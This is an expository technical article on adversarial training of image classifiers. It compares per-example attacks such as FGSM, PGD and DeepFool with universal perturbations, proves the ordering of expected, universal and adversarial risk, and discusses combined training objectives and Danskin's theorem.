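# Universal and per-example perturbations in adversarial training of neural networks

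## What are per-example and universal perturbations, and how does adversarial training use them?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to mislead by training them on inputs deliberately altered to make them fail. These alterations, called perturbations, are usually too small for a person to notice. A per-example perturbation, written $\delta_i$, is a change that an attacker computes for one input. A universal perturbation, written $\delta$, is a single change that the attacker adds to every input, aiming to make the network err on many of them. A training batch can contain either kind, or both along with unaltered data. Most of the founding work dates from 2014 to 2021 and deals with image classifiers.

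### Classifier, loss and gradient

An image classifier takes the pixel values $x$ of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. It labels the image with the class that has the highest probability. The output depends on the network's weights $w$, often millions of numbers, which training adjusts. The loss, $L(w, x, y)$, measures how wrong the output is on an image whose true class is $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, so the loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (how fast the loss changes as each weight changes) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

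Backpropagation also yields the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, and a positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the loss. An attacker can therefore hold the weights fixed and change the image to raise the loss.

The perturbation must be limited, because an attacker who could repaint the whole picture could turn a cat into a dog, and the correct label would then change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. For images, it is usually the largest change allowed to any single pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is $\varepsilon = 8$, about 3% of the scale. The budget only approximates whether the changed image looks the same to a person, but it is easy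 to state and enforce.

An attacker needs the network's weights to compute $\nabla_x L$ exactly. An attacker who has the weights and the architecture is called a white-box attacker. Most of the literature on adversarial training assumes a white-box attacker, because a defence that relies on secret weights fails once they leak.

### Attacks on a single input

The simplest white-box attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss as approximately linear around the input. Under that approximation each pixel contributes separately to the change in loss, so the best move is to push every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction its gradient points. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

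$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Take three pixel values and a budget of 8:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 3 | 200 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.004 | −0.010 | 0.001 |
| FGSM step | +8 | −8 | +8 |
| Value after the step | 128 | −5 | 208 |
| Value after clipping | 128 | 0 | 208 |

The second pixel cannot go below zero, so the attacker clips it to the valid range, a routine step described in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The third pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is a quarter as large, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. The linear approximation predicts a rise in loss of 8 × 0.004 + 3 × 0.010 + 8 × 0.001 = 0.070. That is tiny, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and their contributions add up. Goodfellow and colleagues argued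 that such attacks work mainly because the total effect grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any one pixel stays fixed. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. When Goodfellow's team trained a digit classifier on images with random noise added, it still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples.

A real network's loss is curved, so one long step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

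$$\delta_i^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_i^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x_i + \delta_i^{(t)}, y_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which for the pixel budget clips any entry beyond $\pm\varepsilon$ back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained on CIFAR-10 using 7 steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon = 8$. Seven steps can move a pixel's perturbation from −6 to +8, so the random start does not confine the attack to one corner of the allowed region.

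PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of five sample images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The peaks they found were far apart but had very similar heights. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might exist, and conjectured that attacks using only gradients would rarely find them.

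Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under attack, depends considerably on the choice of attack. One CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, all with the same budget. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the name of the attack and its budget.

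### One perturbation for many inputs

FGSM and PGD both start afresh for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, published at a conference in 2017, asked whether one small pattern could mislead a network on most natural images. Writing $k(x)$ for the label that the network gives to $x$, they required two things of the pattern:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_x\big[\,k(x + \delta) \ne k(x)\,\big] \ge 1 - \tau$$

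The first condition is the budget, which limits the change to each pixel when $p = \infty$ and the Euclidean length of $\delta$ when $p = 2$. The second requires the fooling ratio, the share of images whose label changes when the attacker adds $\delta$, to be at least $1 - \tau$. The tolerance $\tau$ is therefore the largest share of images whose label may stay the same.

Their solver builds on an earlier per-example attack, DeepFool. FGSM spends the whole budget to raise the loss; DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a linear classifier of two classes, whose label is the sign of $f(x) = a \cdot x + b$. The nearest point with a different label lies just across the line $f(x) = 0$, and the shortest way to that line is

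$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|a\|_2^2}\, a$$

For $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$ at the point (4, 2), $f$ equals 10 and the shortest move to the boundary $f(x) = 0$ is (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. For a neural network, DeepFool replaces the curved boundary with a linear approximation at the current point, moves to that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it moves to the nearest of the approximate boundaries at each step. It then lengthens the perturbation by 2% so that the point crosses the boundary. The procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation, but on average it found perturbations about a fifth the size of those from FGSM.

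The universal solver accumulates these small moves over a set of sample images:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$.
2. Take an image $x_i$ and add the current $\delta$. If the label already differs from the label of the clean image, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from $x_i + \delta$ to find the smallest extra change $r$ that alters the label.
4. Add $r$ to $\delta$ and project the result back into the budget.
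5. After each pass over the images, stop if the fooling ratio on them has reached $1 - \tau$. If not, make another pass.

An update to the universal perturbation that moves one image across a decision boundary can move another back, so the algorithm needs several passes over the images. It isn't guaranteed to reach the target fooling rate, and it is slow because it runs DeepFool on one image at a time. Later methods take gradient steps on whole batches instead.

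It nevertheless worked well on the networks of its time. The patterns were computed with $\varepsilon = 10$ from 10,000 training images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Across six networks, they changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the 50,000 validation images, none of which had been used to compute them. For one network, a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the labels of over 30% of the validation images.

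Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the success of universal perturbations to geometry. For each image, the shortest path to a different label has a direction, and these directions cluster in a small part of the space of possible directions. If they were unrelated, a universal perturbation would do little better than noise. A random vector of a set length fooled the network on about 10% of images, a random vector of the same length from that small part fooled it on nearly 38%, and their optimised perturbation fooled it on 85%.

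The fooling ratio is a flawed measure of harm because it ignores the true labels. Suppose a network classifies 70 of 100 images correctly and a perturbation changes 60 labels: 40 from right to wrong, 12 from one wrong class to another, and 8 from wrong to right. The fooling ratio is 60%, which counts the 8 corrections as successes for the attacker. Accuracy under attack, which matters more to the network's user, is 70 − 40 + 8 = 38%. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) gave this flaw as the reason the fooling ratio had become uncommon, and reran the older solver to measure accuracy instead. Using 5,000 images and ten passes, the solver produced a perturbation that lowered VGG16's validation accuracy from 70.9% to 36.0%.

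### What each attacker must know

A per-example attacker must have the input and enough time to compute on it before the network classifies it. Someone uploading a doctored photograph easily meets both conditions, but someone trying to mislead a moving vehicle's camera does not, because each frame is new. A universal attacker computes the perturbation in advance. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, stated the usual assumptions that this attacker knows the network completely and has data resembling the future inputs, but does not know the inputs themselves.

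A sticker on a camera lens fits that description. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film, which appear as faint blurs in the same place in every frame. They chose the dots' positions and colours using the classifier's weights and sample images. On real video, over five pairs of true and target class, the stickers produced the chosen wrong label 52% of the time on average and cut accuracy to 27%. Each sticker targeted one class of object, for instance making keyboards register as computer mice. The perturbation was limited by what blurry dots can do to an image, with no budget per pixel. The result therefore shows that the threat is physically feasible, but does not measure how much damage a pattern with $\varepsilon = 8$ would do. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) applied the idea to traffic signs, with the same simple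 stickers in the same place on every sign.

Universal perturbations are more convenient for the attacker but somewhat weaker than per-example ones. An attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each example could always use the universal one instead, so tailoring never reduces the possible damage. Shafahi and colleagues observed that on ImageNet a per-example budget of 2 was often enough to degrade an ordinary network considerably, whereas work on universal perturbations typically used 10.

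Black-box attackers don't have the network's weights, but they can query it and observe its outputs, or compute a perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box from black-box attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. The CIFAR-10 network that was 50.0% accurate under white-box PGD with 7 steps was 64.2% accurate when the attacker computed perturbations on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% accurate when the attacker computed them on a version trained only on clean images. Universal perturbations also transfer. One computed for the network VGG-19 fooled each of five other architectures on more than 53% of images.

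An attacker can also create a universal perturbation without using gradients. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary search, keeping and recombining the candidate patterns that caused the most errors. The result lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9%, and that of ViT-B/16, a newer transformer, from 81.1% to 58.2%. The search penalised the pattern's overall size but set no strict limit per pixel, so these figures are not directly comparable with those at $\varepsilon = 10$. They do indicate that a single pattern can still greatly reduce the accuracy of standard networks that have no defence.

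### Training on the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples in 2014, which cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The formulation that later work adopted is that of Mądry and colleagues. For a training set of $N$ examples it reads

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(w,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

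The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most on each example while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. The developer runs PGD on each batch, adds the resulting perturbations to the images, and takes an ordinary training step. Each step changes the weights, so PGD must run again for the next batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this alternation for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neural networks meet neither condition, so support for the method comes from experiments in which the loss on perturbed examples fell steadily. If the inner maximum were small for every example, no perturbation within the budget could do much harm, but PGD cannot guarantee this because it may miss harmful perturbations. For universal perturbations, a single $\delta$ replaces all the $\delta_i$ and the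 maximisation moves outside the sum, so the weights must withstand the one pattern that raises the average loss most.

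## How do the per-example and universal worst cases relate?

Three averages of the loss make the comparison between universal and per-example attackers exact. Mummadi and colleagues call them risks. Write $S$ for the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images $x$ and their true classes $y$. Then

$$R_{\text{exp}}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(w, x, y)\big]$$

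$$R_{\text{uni}}(w) = \max_{\delta \in S}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(w, x+\delta, y)\big]$$

$$R_{\text{adv}}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Expected risk is the average loss with no attacker. In universal risk, the attacker picks a single perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes the average loss when added to every image. In adversarial risk, the attacker picks the worst perturbation for each image separately, and the risk is the average of the resulting losses. The maximum is therefore outside the average in universal risk and inside it in adversarial risk. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the three risks are error rates.

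### The ordering and its proof

For any network, and any $S$ that contains the zero perturbation,

$$R_{\text{exp}} \;\le\; R_{\text{uni}} \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the universal attacker can choose $\delta = 0$, which leaves every image unchanged and gives an average loss of exactly $R_{\text{exp}}$. The maximum over $S$ is at least this large.

For the right-hand inequality, fix any $\delta$ in $S$. On each image, the loss under $\delta$ is at most the loss under the worst perturbation for that image:

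$$L(w, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta' \in S} L(w, x+\delta', y)$$

Averaging both sides over the data gives $R_{\text{adv}}$ on the right. The averaged inequality holds for every $\delta$ in $S$, including the one that maximises the left-hand side. That maximum is $R_{\text{uni}}$, so $R_{\text{uni}} \le R_{\text{adv}}$.

The universal and adversarial risks are equal only if a single perturbation is the worst choice, or ties for worst, on almost every image. Only the left-hand inequality requires the zero perturbation to be allowed. Without it, an attacker who had to add a particular pattern might make the images easier to classify.

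### A four-point example

Suppose a linear classifier labels an input positive if its score is above zero. Two positive examples score 0.3 and 0.9, and two negative examples score −0.3 and −0.9. Within the budget, an attacker can move any score by up to 0.5 in either direction. The last column gives the average cross-entropy loss, treating the score as the log-odds of the positive class.

| Attack | Positive, 0.3 | Positive, 0.9 | Negative, −0.3 | Negative, −0.9 | Error | Loss |
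|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0% | 0.448 |
| One shift for all (−0.5) | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −1.4 | 25% | 0.476 |
| One shift per example | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 50% | 0.656 |
| One shift per class | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 50% | 0.656 |

No universal shift can cause more than 25% error. The nearer positive example changes label only if the shift is below −0.3, and the nearer negative example only if it is above +0.3. An attacker who can choose a separate shift for each example, or even just for each class, can change both labels.

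Per-class and per-example attacks are equally strong against every binary linear classifier. If the score is $a \cdot x + b$, adding $\delta$ to any image changes the score by $a \cdot \delta$. If we ignore clipping at the ends of the pixel range, the most damaging perturbation is therefore $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(a)$ for every positive example and $+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(a)$ for every negative one. Both shift the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so a budget of $\varepsilon = 8$ and a sum of 0.0625 give the shift of 0.5 used here.

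If the attacker can shift scores by 1.0, the universal error rises to 50% and the per-example error to 100%. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that when classes are balanced, one vector can fool only half the points of any binary linear classifier, because it shifts the scores of both classes in the same direction.

With more classes the limit is higher. A perturbation that raises the score of one class on every image can cause images from all the other classes to be misclassified as that one, so with 1,000 equally common classes it could in principle cause 99.9% error. Real universal perturbations behave somewhat like this. In their original work, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation for GoogLeNet moved most images into a few dominant labels. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Mummadi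 and colleagues found that an undefended network gave nearly every perturbed image the same wrong label.

### What robustness to one attack implies about the other

For perturbations of size $\varepsilon$, a network's universal error is at most its true per-example error. If the true per-example error is 30%, for example, the universal error is at most 30%. Training on per-example perturbations therefore reduces an upper bound on the universal risk, at least if the attack comes close to the true maximum. Ordinary training reduces a lower bound, which does not limit how high the universal risk can be. A weighted training loss combines the ordinary and per-example losses.

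A network can have low error under universal attack and still fail completely under per-example attack. Suppose each of 10,000 test images is misclassified under some perturbation, but no single perturbation causes more than one error. A universal attack then produces an error rate of at most 0.01%, while a per-example attack makes the network misclassify every image. The exception is a universal error of exactly zero on a finite set of images, because then no perturbation in the budget causes an error on any of them. A network that Shafahi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 against universal perturbations came fairly close to the 10,000-image example, with 91.8% accuracy under universal attack and 17.2% under 20 steps of PGD.

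Part of the gap comes from what each attacker can do to an image. In experiments on street scenes, Mummadi and colleagues observed that per-example perturbations both added patterns, such as vegetation, and weakened existing edges, such as those of windowsills. A universal attacker doesn't know where the edges will be, so it can't erase them and has to add stronger patterns instead. A network can therefore become robust to added patterns while remaining vulnerable to erasure.

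Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) measured another difference between the two kinds of perturbation in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They took images from ten groups of ImageNet classes, added to each a perturbation aimed at a randomly chosen class, and relabelled the image with that class. A new network trained on these images could learn about the real classes only from the perturbations. It correctly classified 74.5% of ordinary test images when trained with per-example perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Apparently, per-example perturbations use many faint patterns that predict the class, and most of these patterns are unavailable to a universal perturbation because it must work on every image.

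### Unequal budgets

The proof assumes that both attackers choose from the same set $S$. If the universal attacker has a larger budget, the right-hand inequality can fail. In the four-point example, a per-example attacker who can shift scores by at most 0.2 causes no errors, while a universal attacker who can shift them by up to 0.5 causes 25%.

The early ImageNet budgets mentioned above, 10 for universal attacks and 2 for per-example ones, are mismatched in this way. Robustness to every per-example perturbation of size 2 guarantees robustness to universal perturbations of size 2, but not of size 10. Training against per-example perturbations of size 10 would restore the guarantee, but Shafahi and colleagues knew of no ImageNet network at the time that could withstand them.

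The original experiments on universal perturbations used two limits on perturbation size, a largest pixel change of 10 and a Euclidean length of 2,000. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 10 meets the first limit but gives a length of about 3,880, which exceeds the second. Changing a single value by 200 exceeds the first limit but meets the second. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so robustness under one limit doesn't imply robustness under the other.

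### Why measured results can break the ordering

Nobody can compute the two maxima exactly for a large network. An attack finds particular perturbations. The loss under them is a lower bound on the true maximum, and the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. If one attack is much weaker than the other, the measured values can be in the wrong order.

Shafahi and colleagues reported a clear case on CIFAR-10:

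| Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under universal attack | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 13.3% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained on FGSM examples | 91.4% | 95.2% | 51.0% | 0.0% |

FGSM is a very poor estimate of the per-example maximum for a network trained on FGSM examples. This is why, in the second row, the network appears to do better under FGSM than under a universal perturbation or no perturbation at all. PGD restores the expected order. The first row contains a milder reversal. An evaluator can avoid such contradictions by counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack tried, including the universal perturbation and no perturbation.

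Estimates of the universal maximum can be just as unreliable. When Shafahi's team attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at $\varepsilon = 8$, a universal perturbation found with plain stochastic gradient steps reduced its accuracy to 42.6%. Perturbations found with three other optimisers reduced it to between 13.1% and 13.8%.

The attacker's loss function matters too. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a universal attack can achieve a high average loss by causing a very high loss on a few images. Over ten images, a loss of 20 on one and 0.1 on each of the rest averages 2.09. This is higher than the average from a loss of 1.5 on every image, even if that means all ten are misclassified. Shafahi's and Mummadi's teams therefore both capped the loss on each image.

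Even well-optimised attacks may miss the worst universal perturbation, so a network's true accuracy under it may well be lower than any published figure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* that existing methods miss stronger perturbations because they optimise against one fixed set of weights and one fixed training set.

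### Why universal perturbations exist

The inequality does not require the universal risk to be much higher than the expected risk. The first experiments traced the difference to directions of weakness that many images share, and later work formalized that observation in theorems.

The *Analysis* of 2017 began with flat decision boundaries. Let $r(x)$ be the shortest perturbation that changes the label of $x$, and suppose that it has length 1 for every image. If these vectors lie almost entirely in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, there is a vector $v$ with

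$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\tau\,(1-\xi)}$$

that changes the labels of at least a share $1-\tau$ of images when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. Here $e$ is 2.718, and $\xi$ measures how far the vectors $r(x)$ stick out of the subspace.

The proof picks $v$ at random within the subspace. A random direction in $m$ dimensions typically overlaps with any given direction by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the attacker has to lengthen the random direction by about $\sqrt{m}$ to cross a boundary at distance 1. If random choices of $v$ succeed on most images on average, at least one choice must succeed on most images. In the full space of $d$ pixel values the factor is $\sqrt{d}$, or about 388 for the 224-by-224 image, while in a shared subspace of 100 dimensions it is 10.

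This explanation is incomplete. The attacker may have to add $v$ to some images and subtract it from others, but a true universal perturbation is the same for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also noted that $m$ is usually larger than the number of classes in deep networks, which makes the bound too loose to explain how small universal perturbations are.

Their second theorem adds curvature. Suppose an image sits at distance 1 from a flat boundary. Moving it parallel to the boundary never changes its label. Now suppose instead that the boundary bends around the image in a circle of radius $R$. A sideways move of length $\sqrt{2R-1}$ then reaches the boundary, which is 3 when $R = 5$ and 5 when $R = 13$. The move works equally well to the left or to the right, so the problem of sign disappears. If the boundary has curvature of at least $\kappa$ around most images, along most directions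 of a shared $m$-dimensional subspace, the theorem guarantees a universal perturbation of length roughly

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

The experiments support this account. The team used 100 images to find the most curved shared directions of LeNet, a small network, on CIFAR-10. They then drew random vectors from the subspace of those directions. These vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool most images, yet they changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images. The original universal solver changed about as many but needed at least 2,000 images to do so. The subspace from the flat model did not reach such rates. The subspaces of two different networks also overlapped, which would explain why universal perturbations transfer.

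*A Method for Computing Class-Wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) emphasizes the flatness of decision boundaries more. On MNIST, a flat plane fitted 38 of the 81 boundaries examined with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. The two findings are compatible because the *Analysis* found that boundaries are nearly flat in random directions and strongly curved in only a few.

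Other attacks exploit shared directions without measuring curvature. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) approximated a network's hidden layers as linear and looked for the perturbation that changes their output most. Their method needed relatively few images. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies a related idea to neural networks that decode noisy communication signals. It averages the outer product of each sample's gradient with itself and computes a universal direction from the resulting matrix.

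Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, explained why training produces shared directions in two-layer networks when the data form $k$ well-separated clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres $\mu_j$ have length $\sqrt{d}$ and labels $y_j = \pm 1$. A robust network exists for such data. It gives each cluster its own neuron, and changing a predicted label takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt{d}/8$. Gradient training in the limit of tiny steps instead leads to networks that are sensitive to all $k$ cluster directions at once.

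A linear classifier shows why this is dangerous. Take orthogonal centres of length $\sqrt{d}$ and weights $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j y_j \mu_j$, so that each centre scores $+1$ or $-1$. Moving an image by $z = \eta \sum_j y_j \mu_j$ changes its score by $\eta k$, because each of the $k$ directions contributes $\eta$. A score of $\pm 1$ therefore reaches zero when $|\eta| = 1/k$, which gives $z$ a length of $\sqrt{d/k}$. With 100 clusters, that is a tenth of the length of a centre. Frei and colleagues proved that a vector with length of this order also flips the labels of nearly all new examples for the trained two-layer networks.

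They describe this perturbation as universal, but the attacker has to subtract $z$ from positive examples and add it to negative ones. That is one shift per class, as in the last row of the four-point table, so the theorem is less informative about a single perturbation for all inputs. An earlier theorem in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) has the same limitation. It covers the training examples themselves and requires them to be few and nearly at right angles to each other. In that paper's experiments, the same vector also changed almost all labels in much larger datasets.

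In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent in a similar setting moves each neuron's weights towards an average of cluster centres. They also proved that training with a separate label for each cluster, instead of two broad classes, yields a network with the best possible order of robustness. This suggests that coarse labels are one cause of the weakness. The proofs cover only two-layer networks and idealised clusters, but experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed similar averaging.

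Adversarial training seems to weaken the shared directions. Gupta and colleagues collected FGSM perturbations for MNIST test images and found the five directions that best summarised them. Random perturbations built from those five directions fooled an ordinary network on 36% of other test images. When the team repeated the procedure on an adversarially trained network, the rate was 1.7%. Part of the drop is because the adversarially trained network is harder to fool in general, but its per-example perturbations were also spread over many more directions.

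## How are clean, per-example and universal batches combined in one objective?

A developer who wants one network to cope with ordinary images, per-example attacks and universal attacks can add up the three risks, each with its own weight. For a training set of $N$ images the loss is

$$J(w) = \frac{\lambda_c}{N}\sum_{i} L(w, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_p}{N}\sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_p} L(w, x_i+\delta_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda_u \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_u} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L(w, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

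The mixing weights $\lambda_c$, $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_u$ are zero or positive and usually sum to 1. Only their ratios matter much, because in plain gradient descent doubling all three has the same effect as doubling the step size. Setting two weights to zero gives ordinary training, per-example adversarial training or purely universal training. The budgets $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_u$ can differ.

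### Separate attacks, one weight update

For fixed network weights, $J$ contains $N+1$ maximisations, and the developer can solve each one separately. Each $\delta_i$ appears in only one summand, so the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes for per-example training. The universal $\delta$ appears only in the third term, so it can also be maximised separately. The mixing weights don't change the best attack on a given network, although they change which network the training produces. The universal term can't be split by image, because all $N$ images share one $\delta$.

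To update the weights, the developer needs the gradient of a function that contains maxima. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, supplies it. Let $\phi(w) = \max_\delta g(w, \delta)$, where $\delta$ ranges over a closed and bounded set and $g$ has a continuous gradient in $w$. If exactly one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla \phi(w) = \nabla_w\, g(w, \delta^*)$$

We can differentiate the maximum over perturbations by finding the worst perturbation and treating it as a constant. For example, $g = 2w\delta - \delta^2$ with $\delta$ between −10 and 10 is largest at $\delta = w$, so its maximum is $\phi(w) = w^2$, which has slope 6 at $w = 3$. Fixing $\delta$ at 3 gives $g = 6w - 9$, which also has slope 6. The slopes match because, although the best $\delta$ changes with $w$, small changes in $\delta$ near the maximum barely affect $g$.

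Applied to the three-term loss, the theorem gives

$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[\lambda_c \nabla_w L(w, x_i, y_i) + \lambda_p \nabla_w L(w, x_i+\delta_i^*, y_i) + \lambda_u \nabla_w L(w, x_i+\delta^*, y_i)\Big]$$

This gradient is only approximate if the attacks miss the true maxima. In the small example, an attack that stopped at $\delta = 2$ would give a slope of 4 instead of 6. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that poor solutions to the inner problem can send the weight update in the wrong direction, and that people routinely stop the attack early anyway.

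The approximation is probably worse for the universal term. A good universal perturbation depends on many images, and Mummadi and colleagues judged that finding a new one for every batch would take too much computation. Training methods therefore reuse an old $\delta$ or approximate it from a few images. Two of the teams mentioned earlier also cap the attacker's loss on each image. If the network trains on the uncapped loss, $\delta$ also maximises a slightly different function from the one the network minimises.

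### When several perturbations tie

A subtler problem arises when more than one perturbation attains the maximum. Mądry and colleagues had derived, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser reduces the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false.

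Cevher's slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a one-line counterexample. Let $g = w\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so that $\phi(w) = |w|$. At $w = 0$ every $\delta$ ties. If the attack returns $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1 and the update pushes $w$ below zero, where the worst-case loss is higher. This happens at any step size. The original proof showed that moving along the gradient raises $\phi$, but when there are ties, moving against the gradient can raise it too.

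The four-point classifier described earlier has this kind of tie, because shifting all scores by −0.5 or by +0.5 gives the same average loss, 0.476. If the universal attack finds the −0.5 shift, the weight update raises the classifier's constant term $b$ to compensate. Raising $b$ by 0.1 lowers the loss under that shift to 0.466 but raises the loss under the +0.5 shift to 0.488, which increases the universal risk.

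Exact ties are presumably rare in large networks, but the PGD restarts described earlier ended at separate peaks of similar height, which suggests that near-ties are common. Latorre's team proposed combining the gradients from several perturbations instead of following one. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this as a search for the best weighted combination. In the example $g = w\delta$, the gradients for $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ cancel when weighted equally, which correctly leaves $w$ at zero.

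On CIFAR-10, the combined direction raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable than PGD training. But PGD training did better on networks with the usual building blocks, batch normalisation and ReLU units, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. So the theory is flawed, but there is little sign that the flaw does much harm in practice.

### Two-term losses in earlier work

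Most published objectives keep only two of the three terms. Mummadi and colleagues write the standard loss of adversarial training as

$$\sigma\, R_{\text{adv}}(w) + (1-\sigma)\, R_{\text{exp}}(w)$$

which is the three-term loss with $\lambda_p = \sigma$, $\lambda_c = 1 - \sigma$ and $\lambda_u = 0$. The half-and-half loss sets $\sigma = 0.5$. Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used it as a baseline. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) also gives the clean and PGD losses equal weight, and reports better performance than from training on PGD examples alone.

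Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, controlled the number of perturbed images and their weight separately. In a batch of $m$ images they perturbed $k$ and left the rest clean:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k) + \lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L + \lambda \sum_{\text{perturbed}} L\Big)$$

They used $m = 32$, $k = 16$ and $\lambda = 0.3$. The perturbed half of the batch therefore had 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the total weight, which corresponds to $\sigma = 0.23$. They also drew a random budget between 0 and 16 for each image, because networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

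Mixing in clean images did not make up for a weak attack during training, as with the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier. At $\varepsilon = 8$, Kurakin's network classified 74.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly under the one-step attack it was trained on, but only 3.0% under a multi-step version.

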